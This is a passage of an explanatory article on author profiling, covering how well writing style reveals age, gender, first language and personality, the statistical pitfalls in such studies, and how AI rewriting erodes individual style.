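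Chen and colleagues tested how well profilers carry over between two much larger English collections, one of blogs and one of social media conversations. They trained several classifiers, and a neural model called RoBERTa was generally the best. On blogs, its accuracy for gender was 79% after training on other blogs and 69% after training on conversations. Guessing would give 50%. For age, with three groups, its accuracy fell from 76% to 38%, below the 42% it would have reached by always choosing the most common group.

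Some of the stylistic differences also changed direction. Women used more adjectives than men in the English conversations, but men used more in a comparable Spanish collection. A real difference in style might appear only in certain genres, and the blog posts were also much longer, so poor transfer doesn't prove that the original accuracy came from topic. But the 76% is the accuracy of age prediction on those blogs, not in general.

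### From a correlation to an accuracy

Psychologists usually report the link between a cue and a trait as a correlation. To see what it means for guessing, suppose that the rate of "I" and a score for worry both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and correlate at $r$. Divide people at the median of each, and guess that everyone who uses "I" more than the median is also an above-median worrier. The proportion of correct guesses is

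$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from geometry. With both measures on a standard scale, we can write the trait as $rX+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$, where $X$ is the cue and $E$ is everything unrelated to it. If we plot each person at $(X, E)$, the points form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction from its center. The guess is wrong in two opposite wedges, where the cue is above its median and the trait is below, or the reverse. Each wedge has an angle of $\arccos(r)$, so together they contain $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the people. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

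| Correlation r | Accuracy on a median split |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 80% |

A correlation of 0.1 is thus only slightly better than a coin toss for judging one person, though it may still matter for comparing the averages of large groups. Accuracy of 80% on a median split would need a correlation of about 0.8, so a paper that reports such accuracy for a personality trait needs especially good controls for topic. Some studies drop people near the middle and compare only high and low scorers, which raises accuracy by making the task easier.

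For two groups of equal size, the corresponding measure is $d$, the difference between their averages in standard deviations. If both groups have normal distributions with the same spread, the best cut-off gives an accuracy of $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is then 54% when $d$ is 0.2 and 60% when $d$ is 0.5.

Weak cues can add up. When cues are uncorrelated with one another, their squared correlations with the trait add, so sixteen cues of 0.1 combine to $\sqrt{16\times0.1^2}=0.4$ and raise accuracy from 53% to 63%. Real cues overlap, because a text with many nouns also tends to have many articles and prepositions. If $k$ cues each correlate at $r$ with the trait and at $\rho$ with one another, the combined correlation is

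$$R=\sqrt{\frac{k\,r^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho=0.3$, the same sixteen cues reach only 0.17, or about 55% accuracy.

### When the trait is rare

A profiler's accuracy in a balanced sample can be very misleading when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose 8% of people have a condition, and a profiler has 70% sensitivity (it flags 70% of those who have it) and 70% specificity (it clears 70% of those who don't). Among 1,000 people, 80 have the condition and the profiler flags 56 of them. It also flags 276 of the 920 without it. Only 56 of the 332 flagged people, about 17%, have the condition.

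If half of the sample had the condition, as in many research datasets, 70% of the people flagged by the same profiler would have it, because there would be far fewer people without the condition to flag by mistake. Overall accuracy can also mislead. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 92% of the 1,000 people correctly, compared with the profiler's 70%.

### Labels and small samples

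A profiler learns from labels that may be wrong. Chen and colleagues used self-reported ages and genders, and had to remove posts by people pretending to be minors. Random errors in the test labels make a profiler look worse than it is. If 10% of the labels in a balanced two-group test are wrong at random, a profiler that is 80% accurate will appear to be 74% accurate.

Researchers sometimes infer the labels instead. Herring and Paolillo inferred bloggers' gender from names, explicit statements and words like "wife" or "boyfriend", and left out bloggers whose gender was unclear. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it can inflate a profiler's accuracy because it excludes the people who are hardest to classify. If the clues behind the labels remain in the text, a classifier can also learn to find them.

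Testing many features on few authors also produces false discoveries. With 256 features and the usual 5% threshold, about 13 will appear significant even if none is linked to the trait. With 40 authors, the strongest of 256 independent features that have no link to the trait would typically show a correlation of about 0.45 with it. Researchers therefore need to choose features using only the training authors and measure accuracy on other authors.

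Real effects also tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. With 40 authors, a correlation must reach about 0.31 to be significant, so a cue with a true correlation of 0.1 can reach significance only if chance inflates it to at least three times its true size. A larger study will probably find a correlation closer to 0.1. Genre adds to the problem. Of the twelve word groups that Herring and Paolillo expected to differ by gender, only three differed in the expected direction.

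### Text edited by AI

Since late 2022, a growing share of writing has passed through a chatbot. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite 300 personal stories, and measured 13 features of style. When asked only to improve the stories, all three models changed each feature in the same direction. On average, the share of function words fell by 8%, first-person pronouns by 9% and contractions by 31%. Commas rose by 67%, and the proportion of stories with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller.

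The differences between people shrank as well as the averages shifting, with Claude's rewrites varying less than the originals on 45 of 58 features. A shift in the average alone wouldn't erase those differences. If everyone lost 8% of their function words, the heaviest users would still be the heaviest. Van Nuenen also checked whether the original closest in style to each rewrite was its source. It was for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, against 0.3% by chance. These figures may exaggerate the loss of individual differences, since a uniform shift would also cause some mismatches.

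Heavier editing makes authors much harder to identify. In Malik and Awan's tests on blogs, heavy rewriting lowered LUAR's accuracy by 66.5 percentage points, while a conventional grammar corrector lowered it by 15. More text helped only a little after heavy rewriting. Among 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify everyone, but accuracy with rewritten messages levelled off at about 50%. However, LUAR had learned each author's style from unedited text and might have done better with edited examples.

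People who revise an AI draft recover only part of their style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's unassisted writing, but the results remained closer to the AI's style. Participants still felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unassisted writing did. Human and AI editing seem to have different effects. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares the two on 86 essays from 2021 and finds that the models moved the essays in a common direction, away from the revisions people had made.

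These results concern individual style, and the evidence on traits is more mixed. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on original texts by people with known traits, then tested them on versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini. The F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, fell from 0.351 to 0.260 for age group, close to the random baseline of 0.244. For gender it fell from 0.694 to 0.623, against a baseline of 0.495, so the classifiers kept almost two thirds of their advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage probably came from content, which the rewriting was meant to preserve.

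The errors were skewed, because rewriting made the classifiers more likely to label authors as older, male and Democrat. Sourati and colleagues also report that rewriting removed many links between words and traits, but some of those changes were tiny. The correlation between pronouns and extraversion, for example, went from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it non-significant. The correlation between negative emotion words and neuroticism was essentially unchanged, going from 0.190 to 0.199.

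Heavy AI rewriting therefore removes much of an individual's style and weakens the signs of some traits, while light correction has much less effect. Rewriting can also add false signals if one group uses it more than another. If younger people used chatbots more, a profiler could learn to treat a chatbot's dashes as a sign of youth.

### A checklist for reading a profiling paper

- Look for the baseline. An accuracy of 60% is good with five equal groups and poor with two.
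- Check that no writer is in both the training and test sets, and that signatures and names are gone.
- Find out how well a model does with content words alone. If it nearly matches the full system, topic could explain the result.
- Ask whether the groups wrote in the same genre, and whether the profiler still works in another one.
- Convert the correlation or $d$ into an accuracy, and see whether the study left out people with middling scores.
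- For a rare trait, work out what share of the people flagged would really have it.
- See where the labels came from, and whether a classifier could find the same clues in the text.
- Compare the number of features with the number of authors (not texts), and look for a replication on new people.
- If the texts date from after 2022, check whether the researchers considered AI editing.

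## Inferring age, gender and first language

Age, gender and first language can be labelled more reliably than personality or mood. Everyone has one date of birth and most people have one first language, whereas a worry score depends on the questionnaire and perhaps on the day. Some labels are still wrong, since bloggers can lie about their age.

Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, compared how well style and content reveal such traits. Their style features were the rates of articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, prepositions and pronouns, and of subgroups such as first-person pronouns. Their content features were the 1,000 words that best separated the groups in texts set aside for this purpose. In the table, the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

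| Trait | Texts | Baseline | Style | Content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | Blogs by 19,320 people | 50.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Age (3 groups) | The same blogs | 42.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.7% |
| First language (5 groups) | 1,290 student essays in English | 20.0% | 65.1% | 82.3% | 79.3% |
| Neuroticism (2 groups) | 198 student essays | 50.0% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

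The blogs form the Blog Authorship Corpus, which Chen and colleagues later used in their transfer tests. According to Bar-Ilan University's *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, it contains 681,288 posts from August 2004 or earlier, or about 7,250 words per person. The age groups are 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47. Leaving out the ages in between keeps long-running blogs from spanning two groups, but it makes the groups easier to tell apart.

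The first-language essays came from university students in Russia, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, France and Spain, with 258 from each country, and were 579 to 846 words long. The texts for neuroticism, roughly the tendency to worry, came from psychology students who wrote down their thoughts for 20 minutes. The comparison covers only students whose neuroticism scores were in the top or bottom third.

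Style alone predicted all four traits better than the baseline. A single measure would need a $d$ of about 1.2 to match the 72% accuracy for gender. That is a large difference, but reaching this accuracy took many features and thousands of words per person.

For the blogs, adding style to content raised accuracy by only 1.0 point for gender and 2.2 points for age, so the two kinds of feature must carry much of the same information. In another analysis of the same blogs, *Mining the Blogosphere*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues found that controlling for style almost eliminated the gender differences in content, and vice versa. They suggest that the choice of content may determine style, or that something else, such as genre, may shape both. For the student essays, adding style to content lowered accuracy for first language from 82.3% to 79.3%. It raised accuracy for neuroticism from 53.0%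 to 63.1%, but style alone was even more accurate.

Using function words alone, instead of the full set of style features, lowered accuracy by 5–10% in each experiment. But *Mining the Blogosphere* reports 69.4% accuracy for age from function words alone, slightly above the 66.9% in the table, so the figures depend on how researchers build the function-word list.

### Markers of age and gender

Women's blogs had more personal pronouns, such as "I", "me" and "my". Men's had more determiners and prepositions, such as "the" and "of". The strongest style markers for teenagers were "im", "so", "thats", "dont" and "cant". Bloggers in their twenties and thirties had the same strongest markers, determiners and prepositions, which suggests that style mainly separated teenagers from adults. With content words included, the classifier could tell teenagers from the oldest group with over 96% accuracy,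 but it still had more trouble with people in their twenties.

The content markers for teenagers included "school" but also "haha", "lol" and "wanna", which are not tied to any topic. Some of the advantage that content features had over style features in inferring age therefore came from style.

Age and gender also share many markers. Argamon and colleagues examined 316 words that were informative about both. Except for "husband", the words women used more were also the ones younger bloggers used more. A blogger who often writes "I" might be a woman, a teenager or someone keeping a diary. In the original sample, over 60% of bloggers aged 17 or under were female and over 60% of older ones were male. If the researchers had not balanced the groups, a classifier could have guessed gender partly from signs of age.

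### Ageing, generation and date

Pennebaker and Stone found a similar change in pronouns, according to The New Republic's *Facebook Study*. The use of first-person singular pronouns fell with age, while the use of "we" and related words rose. The material they studied included the works of ten well-known authors from the past 500 years.

Comparing people of different ages at one time does not show that anyone's writing changed with age. A 15-year-old blogger in 2004 was born around 1989 and a 40-year-old around 1964, so their writing may differ because of ageing or because they grew up in different decades. Following one author through life removes differences in birth year, but other people's English may also have changed between the author's early and late works.

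The problem is partly mathematical. Suppose the rate of a word depends on the writer's age $A$, year of birth $B$ and the date of writing $D$:

$$\text{rate}=aA+bB+cD,\qquad A=D-B$$

If we add any number $k$ to both $a$ and $b$ and subtract it from $c$, the predicted rates stay the same, so we cannot find the right values by collecting more data. Researchers need another assumption, such as that the language as a whole did not change over the period.

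Rosenthal and McKeown (2011), in *Age Prediction in Blogs*, looked for differences between generations. They tried to tell whether the writers of about 24,500 American blogs were born before or after a cut-off year, testing every year from 1975 to 1988. The cut-offs 1977, 1979, 1982, 1983 and 1984 worked significantly better than the others. Using both the text and online behaviour, such as the number of friends, they reached an accuracy of about 80% for 1979 and 82% for 1984. People born in those years were at college when instant messaging, texting and social networks were spreading. Rosenthal and McKeown think this changed how they wrote.

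However, every blogger's latest post dated from 2009 or 2010, so those born after 1979 were also no older than about 30. Using birth year instead of age therefore does not separate the effects of generation and age. The differences between cut-offs are better evidence for a generational effect, since ageing probably changes writing more gradually, but finishing college or starting a family could also change it abruptly.

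The same researchers repeated the three-group age task with people aged 18–22, 28–32 and 38–42. Using style and content together, they reached only 57% accuracy, against a baseline of 48%. This is far below the result for the 2004 blogs, perhaps because the new sample had no younger teenagers and less text per person.

The link between slang and age depends especially on when the text was written. Someone who wrote "lol" at 15 in 2004 is about 37 in 2026, and if they still use it, a classifier trained on blogs from that time could mistake them for a teenager. Missing apostrophes may also have become less informative now that phones often insert them.

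### How a first language shows

First-language transfer means carrying habits from a first language into a second. Russian, for example, has no articles, so a Russian student writing in English has to decide before each noun whether to use "a", "the" or nothing. Native speakers do this without thinking, but the student sometimes forgets and writes "I opened door" instead of "I opened the door". Over a whole essay, the student therefore uses "the" less often than a native speaker would.

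Word order can also carry over from a first language. French puts "beaucoup" ("very much") between the verb and its object, so a French student may write "I like very much films". Counting part-of-speech sequences could catch this error, which counts of single function words would miss.

Transfer also affects correct English. Argamon and colleagues found that French students favoured "indeed" and Bulgarian students "however", and suggested that people overuse English words with a common equivalent in their own language. Spelling errors also help identify a writer's first language. For example, speakers of Romance languages often write "o" for another vowel, as in "outhor". Adding such errors to the style features raised accuracy to over 80%.

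One of their explanations wrongly groups Bulgarian with Russian and Czech as languages without a definite article. Bulgarian has one, attached to the end of the word. If Bulgarian students used "the" less, the reason must be something else, such as how they learned English or what they were writing about.

The 82.3% accuracy from content words probably reflects differences in essay topics as well as first language. The students wrote on set topics, and the instructions may have differed between countries. The markers for Spanish included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle", the name of a character in Oliver Goldsmith's play *She Stoops to Conquer*, so some of the Spanish students were probably writing about English drama. Argamon and colleagues consider these content differences most likely artefacts. Different topics could also have affected the function words, though probably less.

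A writer's first language can leave much stronger evidence in a text than personality does. Suppose an essay needs 50 articles, and Russian students omit one in ten while native speakers omit one in 500 (these rates are invented). Three omissions are then about 970 times as probable from a Russian student as from a native speaker. No count of "I" could be such strong evidence of worry, because calm people also use the word often. Articles also come up in almost every sentence, and most learners with the same first language have the same difficulty with them. Worry varies by degree and may not affect a particular sentence.

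Russian and Czech students are harder to tell apart, since neither language has articles. Even so, guesses based on style picked the right first language out of five 65% of the time. They used about 700 words, a tenth of the text available for inferring age and gender. The signs of a first language would probably be fainter in more fluent writers.

### The PAN shared tasks

PAN is a series of competitions in text analysis. In its shared tasks, the organisers release labelled texts, teams build programs, and the organisers test those programs on other texts. The author profiling task began in 2013 with age and gender, and attracted 21 teams. In 2015, the task added personality and used texts from Twitter (Rangel, Celli and colleagues, 2015, *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015*).

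The 2016 PAN task tested whether profilers work across genres. Teams trained their programs on Twitter, and the organisers tested them on social media, blogs, essays and reviews (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, 2016). Comparing results across years, the organisers found that changing genre had no strong effect for English social media but a strong one for Spanish, especially for age. For blogs, changing genre sometimes improved results. The organisers suggest that tweets make good training material because they are spontaneous and each user writes many of them.

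A classifier can do better in an unfamiliar genre than in the one it was trained on, because some genres are easier. The gender classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on social media conversations scored 64% on other conversations and 5 points higher on blogs. But a classifier trained on blogs scored 10 points higher than this one on blogs and 9 points lower on conversations. A fair test of transfer between genres therefore compares two classifiers on the same texts, one trained on that genre and one trained on another.

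In 2017 the task dropped age and returned to Twitter for both training and testing. PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017) lists a best average accuracy of 82.5% for gender across four languages, compared with 67.6% for a simple classifier using the 1,000 most common words. Teams also had to identify the regional variety of the language. The best could tell which of six English-speaking countries a user came from about 90% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Spelling conventions probably helped, and place names and local news may have too, but the scores do not show how much each contributed.

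### Gender or social role?

A classifier can guess gender accurately without having found a style that belongs to gender. Bamman and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, observed that male authors used more names of people, places and other specific things. This may be partly because their hobbies and careers involve many such names. A classifier that relies on names may therefore be learning how the men and women in one collection spend their time. The linguist Deborah Cameron argues more broadly that people construct and perform gender in social situations, so gender itself needs explaining and cannot be treated as a fixed cause of how they write.

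Argamon and colleagues reply that the same differences in pronouns, articles and prepositions appear in fiction, non-fiction and blogs, so a particular hobby or job is unlikely to explain them. This is a good reply to the claim that only topic matters, but a weaker one to the claim about roles, because women may write more personal texts within each of these broad categories. Herring and Paolillo found such a division between diary and filter blogs.

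Topic can mislead a classifier even when men and women have similar interests. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, the five most common topics were almost the same for men and women of the same age group, but topic still skewed the classifier's errors.

The cause may not matter for some uses, such as a company finding out who reviews its products, where any cue that works on those reviews will do. But a cue that comes from a role may fail when the genre changes or when more women take up the role. The 72% in the table is best read as the accuracy of guessing gender from the style of blogs in 2004, including any effect of women keeping more diaries.

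### A 17-year-old mistaken for an adult

Language models can make similar mistakes about age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three handwritten answers to the extra-credit question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" from a college biology exam. The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The youngest began, "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations depending on the person." The oldest wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey.

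In July 2026 Lee asked six models to match the answers to the three writers' ages and genders. In a separate test, the models had to estimate each writer's age without seeing the options. Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17.

| Model | Correct matches for the 17-year-old's answer | Correct age estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33 of 36 | 26% |
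| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 17 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 of 40 | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4 of 42 | 0% |

So three models usually gave an adult the teenager's answer, one was right half the time, and two were usually right. All six did badly without the options. The three weakest models were overconfident: their average reported confidence was 73% to 88%.

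When Lee told Claude that the answers came from a community-college biology final, its accuracy across all three answers fell from 94% to 69%. Reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

The study shows that several models can confidently misjudge a formal young writer, but not how often they do so. Lee ran 1,081 sessions, but they repeated the same three texts, so the large number only makes the results for those texts more precise. Lee also chose the texts because they go against the stereotype. Formal writing may well be a sign of age on average, so a profiler that relies on it could be accurate for most writers and still misjudge these texts.

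Three answers are also too few to separate style from content. The teenager wrote formally but also abstractly, while the adults mentioned a car, a phone and hockey. The answers are about 37 to 56 words long, too short to measure function-word rates reliably. Lee had no human judges for comparison, and the signed originals have been lost, so nobody can check the recorded ages against them.

Other systems have made the opposite mistake. According to Time's *Niiiiiiiiice* (2013), a program by the researcher Dong Nguyen guessed that a 24-year-old Twitter user was 17 because the user wrote like a teenager, with many self-references and oddly placed punctuation. Estimating how common either error is would require testing hundreds of writers, chosen without regard to how typical they sound for their age.

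## Inferring personality and political ideology

Researchers usually measure personality by questionnaire, and most use the Big Five, a model that describes personality with five broad traits. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) lists typical adjectives for each trait: outgoing and talkative for extraversion, trusting and kind for agreeableness, self-controlled and thorough for conscientiousness, anxious and touchy for neuroticism, and intellectual and artistic for openness. Some researchers reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability.

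In the Big Five Inventory, a common personality questionnaire, people rate 44 statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Suppose Maya gives 5 to "worries a lot" and 2 to "is relaxed, handles stress well". Agreeing with the second statement indicates low neuroticism, so the scorer reverses her 2 to a 4. Her neuroticism score on these two statements is their average, 4.5, though the actual score averages eight statements. There is no natural boundary on this scale between neurotic and calm people.

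Short questionnaires are less consistent than long ones. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a trait's statements agree with one another, is 0.40 for agreeableness in a test with two statements per trait and 0.90 in a test with 300 statements altogether. An unreliable score weakens a correlation just as a short text does. Researchers often correct for this:

$$\rho=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

If a questionnaire has an alpha of 0.64, correcting for its measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.08 to 0.10. The corrected value estimates the correlation with a perfectly measured trait.

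### Correlations with single features

In 1999 psychologists compared LIWC results for more than 1,200 students with their Big Five questionnaire scores, and called the effects modest. Many similar studies followed. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) is a meta-analysis of 52 LIWC categories, covering 31 samples and 85,724 people. The table gives uncorrected correlations between LIWC categories and self-reported traits, from about 84,000 people. The last two columns show how much the best weighted combination of categories explains of the variation in each trait.

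| Trait | Strongest function-word link | Strongest content-word link | Explained by function words | Explained by content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Articles, 0.08 | Family and home, −0.07 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Conscientiousness | Negations, −0.06 | Negative emotion and swearing, −0.10 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Extraversion | "We", 0.06 | Social words, 0.07 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Agreeableness | "We", 0.06 | Anger, −0.11 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
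| Emotional stability | "I", −0.09 | Negative emotion, −0.11 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

On average, function words explain 1.1% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 and an accuracy of 53% on a median split. All the categories together explain 4.1%, which raises the accuracy to about 56%. Content words have 37 categories and function words have only nine, but function words predict about as well per category. They predict emotional stability better than they predict the other traits, which fits the student essays in which style predicted neuroticism better than content did.

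The meta-analysis has no categories for punctuation, and there is little other evidence. Schwartz and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people high in openness use more quotations. Their writing would therefore contain more quotation marks, but arguably only because they like quoting others.

Correlations are larger when each person supplies more text. In a collection of nearly 700 blogs, averaging about 115,000 words each, articles such as "the" correlated 0.20 with openness, first-person singular pronouns 0.12 with neuroticism, and negations −0.17 with conscientiousness. The strongest correlation for any word category was −0.23, between anger words and agreeableness. Half of the 30 links reported for student essays in 1999 also appeared in the blogs. Some single words correlated more strongly than any category, including "of" with openness (0.29) and "awful" with neuroticism (0.26).

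A link between a trait and a function word can still come from genre. Bloggers high in openness also used "poet", "novel" and "culture" more, and people who review novels write more formally than people who describe their weekends. Koutsoumpis and colleagues unintentionally illustrated this when they ran LIWC on their own paper as a joke. Its many long words and articles, both typical of academic prose, would suggest openness, emotional stability and low extraversion.

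The links between word use and personality also vary in strength by genre. The corrected correlation between use of "we" and agreeableness was 0.11 in more formal texts and 0.03 in informal ones.

Broad traits can also hide opposite correlations. Openness, for example, includes both an interest in art and an interest in ideas. Among the bloggers, positive emotion words correlated 0.18 with interest in art and −0.24 with interest in ideas, even though people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

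Schwartz and colleagues collected 15.4 million Facebook messages by about 75,000 volunteers who had taken a personality test. Instead of using fixed word lists, they extracted 24,530 words and phrases from the messages, along with 500 topics, which are groups of words that a program found occurring together. They tested each feature separately against each trait, adjusting for age and gender. To limit false discoveries, they made the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests. Thousands of words were still significantly associated with conscientiousness, compared with 13 in the study of bloggers.

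Many of the new findings concern what people do and like. Emotionally stable people mentioned basketball, snowboarding, church and meetings more often, and introverts mentioned anime and manga more often. More neurotic people used "depressed" and "sick of" more often. These words help predict personality, but a study that relies on them mostly measures interests and moods that people write about openly.

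### Why observers' ratings match language better

In five of the samples, other people also rated the writers or speakers, 1,637 in all. LIWC categories explained 38.5% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 5.1% for self-reports (both figures are corrected for unreliable questionnaires). Chance inflates the first figure somewhat, but far too little to explain the difference, since 50 random categories would explain only about 3% of the variation among 1,637 people.

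| Cue | Trait | Correlation with self-reports | Correlation with observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | Emotional stability | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| Articles | Emotional stability | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Swearing | Agreeableness | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| Swearing | Extraversion | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| "I" | Conscientiousness | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Tentative words | Openness | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Number of words | Extraversion | 0.03 | 0.27 |

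The most likely explanation is that observers and writers base their judgments on different evidence. A stranger who reads someone's posts or listens to a recording has little other information, so the words largely determine the rating. When people rate themselves, they draw on years of behaviour, most of which never appears in the text. For example, a reader may conclude that a man who swears in his posts is disagreeable, but the man may know that he swears mainly among friends.

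Psychologists therefore distinguish a cue's validity (its correlation with the trait) from its utilisation (its correlation with observers' judgments). In 20 of the 260 possible pairs of trait and category, the category correlated in the same direction with both self-reports and observers' ratings of the trait. These pairs are the "kernel of truth" in the paper's title. Function words appear among them only for emotional stability, where the cues include "I", pronouns in general, negations and articles. People who often use "I" do tend to be somewhat less emotionally stable, but observers give the word much more weight than its validity justifies. Other stereotypes, such as the idea that people who swear are extraverts, have almost no support in self-reports.

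If observers rely on weak cues, their ratings should agree poorly with self-reports. In one study, where a single observer rated each of 942 people, the correlations ranged from 0.03 for agreeableness to 0.13 for extraversion. Correlations were higher, between 0.21 and 0.41, in a study that recorded 96 people's everyday speech for two days and used six observers. Averaging six ratings cancels out some individual errors, and the recordings may also reveal more than a text.

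Self-reports can also be wrong, because people can misjudge or flatter themselves. A longtime friend might rate someone more accurately than either a stranger or the person themselves. But a stranger's rating is an especially poor test for a profiler, since both rely on the same text. A program trained on such ratings could learn to predict first impressions very well while learning little about personality.

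### Predicting personality from whole texts

In the 2015 PAN author profiling task, teams predicted Twitter users' Big Five scores on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. *Identification of Author Personality Traits using Stylistic Features* (Pervaz, Ameer et al., 2015) describes an entry based only on style, with 29 features such as sentence length, syllables per word and the rates of commas, articles and pronouns. In English, its typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.196 for conscientiousness to 0.317 for emotional stability.

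An error of 0.2 on a scale one unit wide sounds small. However, a program that gives everyone the average score has an error equal to the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma$, so the result means little unless we know $\sigma$. For the best straight-line prediction from a cue that correlates at $r$ with the trait, the error is

$$\text{RMSE}=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Even a correlation of 0.3, which would be good for personality prediction, reduces the error by only 5%. Pervaz and colleagues give no baseline, so their figures do not show whether the features helped. The lowest error for any trait, 0.087 for openness in Dutch, may simply mean that the Dutch users had similar scores. The training data included only 34 Dutch users.

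The same team found that the most useful features across languages were the share of questions, average sentence length, and the rates of commas, full stops and punctuation overall. This is some evidence that punctuation and rhythm carry information about authors. But the team chose these features to infer age and gender as well as personality, and tweets contain few long sentences.

Larger datasets have made it clearer how well prediction works. For *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, Gjurković (2025) collected 17 million Reddit comments by over 10,000 users and took personality labels from test results the users had posted. Predicted Big Five scores correlated with these results at 0.2 to 0.4, and predictions were best for extraversion. Correlations of this size would mean 56% to 63% accuracy in guessing whether a user is above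 or below the median on a trait. On the same site, classifiers identified gender with over 90% accuracy, and predictions of age correlated with the true values at up to 0.7.

Age and gender can distort personality prediction. For example, Gjurković notes that a model could mistake young people's slang and short sentences for signs of impulsiveness or low conscientiousness. If younger people in a sample are less conscientious on average, this mistake improves the model's accuracy, which can hide the error even though the model may misjudge a conscientious teenager. The study's sample also has higher openness and lower extraversion than the general population.

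Gjurković then tried a method that uses language models to compare people's statements with items from personality questionnaires. For example, if someone writes "I left the party after ten minutes again", that might match an item about avoiding crowds. The method adds up such matches and can leave a trait unscored when it finds too few. Its assessments were comparable to those of human judges, and users can check which statements led to each score. But it matches statements by meaning, so its success is not evidence that language models can infer personality from style. Matching human judges is also less impressive if those judges rely on stereotypes.

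### Do passing states matter more than traits?

All these studies treat personality as fixed. In January 2026, Harry, Ngong and colleagues argued in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* that this misses most of the variation. They took three posts from different forums by each of 1,667 Reddit users, and had GPT-4o fill in personality and other questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. At this stage, GPT-4o was given only features that two other methods had extracted from the posts. One method counted words from dictionaries, and the other used a language model to find psychological patterns.

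The researchers then calculated what share of the variation in the scores comes from lasting differences between people:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\text{variance of traits}}{\text{variance of traits}+\text{variance of states}+\text{variance of errors}}$$

The average over 26 scales was 0.27. The researchers concluded that about 73% of the variation in expressed psychology comes from passing states, and that context matters two to three times as much as stable differences between people.

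But the 73% includes measurement error, which may account for most of it. When Harry and colleagues compared the two extraction methods, scores for the same trait in the same post correlated at only 0.06. If both methods measured a real state, such as anxiety while writing the post, their scores should agree much more closely.

The researchers put more weight on another comparison, in which they correlated each post's 26 scores from one method with its 26 scores from the other. The average correlation was 0.71. But the scales have different ranges and typical values. In the sample profiles, scores are usually around 5 for concern for others' welfare and around 2 for willingness to gamble. If the comparison used raw scores, as the formula suggests, even two strangers' profiles would look similar.

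The trait share of 0.27 is also doubtful. Suppose every score were a random number with a variance of 1. The averages of three scores per user would still vary, with a variance of 1/3. If researchers counted all of that as differences between people, they would get

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+1}=0.25$$

The reported values for the 26 scales lie between 0.25 and 0.31. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error in the users' averages inflates their estimate of the trait share. If they did not correct for this, the true value would be only about 0.04. They argue that pure noise would have produced more varied results across the scales, but with 1,667 users it would produce almost the same value for every scale.

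The scores contain some signal, since posts in a forum for people considering suicide scored higher on neuroticism and posts about personal finance scored higher on the value of security. But content could easily explain these differences, because people in the first forum often describe their distress directly. Subtracting each forum's average left the trait share almost unchanged, at 0.266, so forum-wide style is unlikely to explain the main result. This also suggests that the forum, the only context the study measured, explains little of the variation within people.

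It is still plausible that one post reveals more about the occasion than about the person. Psychologists who measure people's behaviour repeatedly often find trait shares of 0.2 to 0.4. But a low share in single posts does not prevent a profiler from inferring traits from many posts. The reliability of an average of $n$ posts is

$$R_n=\frac{n\times\text{ICC}}{1+(n-1)\times\text{ICC}}$$

With an ICC of 0.27, ten posts give a reliability of 0.79, but with an ICC of 0.04, reaching the same reliability takes about 90 posts. People's word use is quite stable in large samples. When researchers randomly split the posts of each of the nearly 700 blogs in half, LIWC category rates in the two halves correlated at 0.81 on average. Some of this stability comes from bloggers returning to the same subjects.

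### Political ideology

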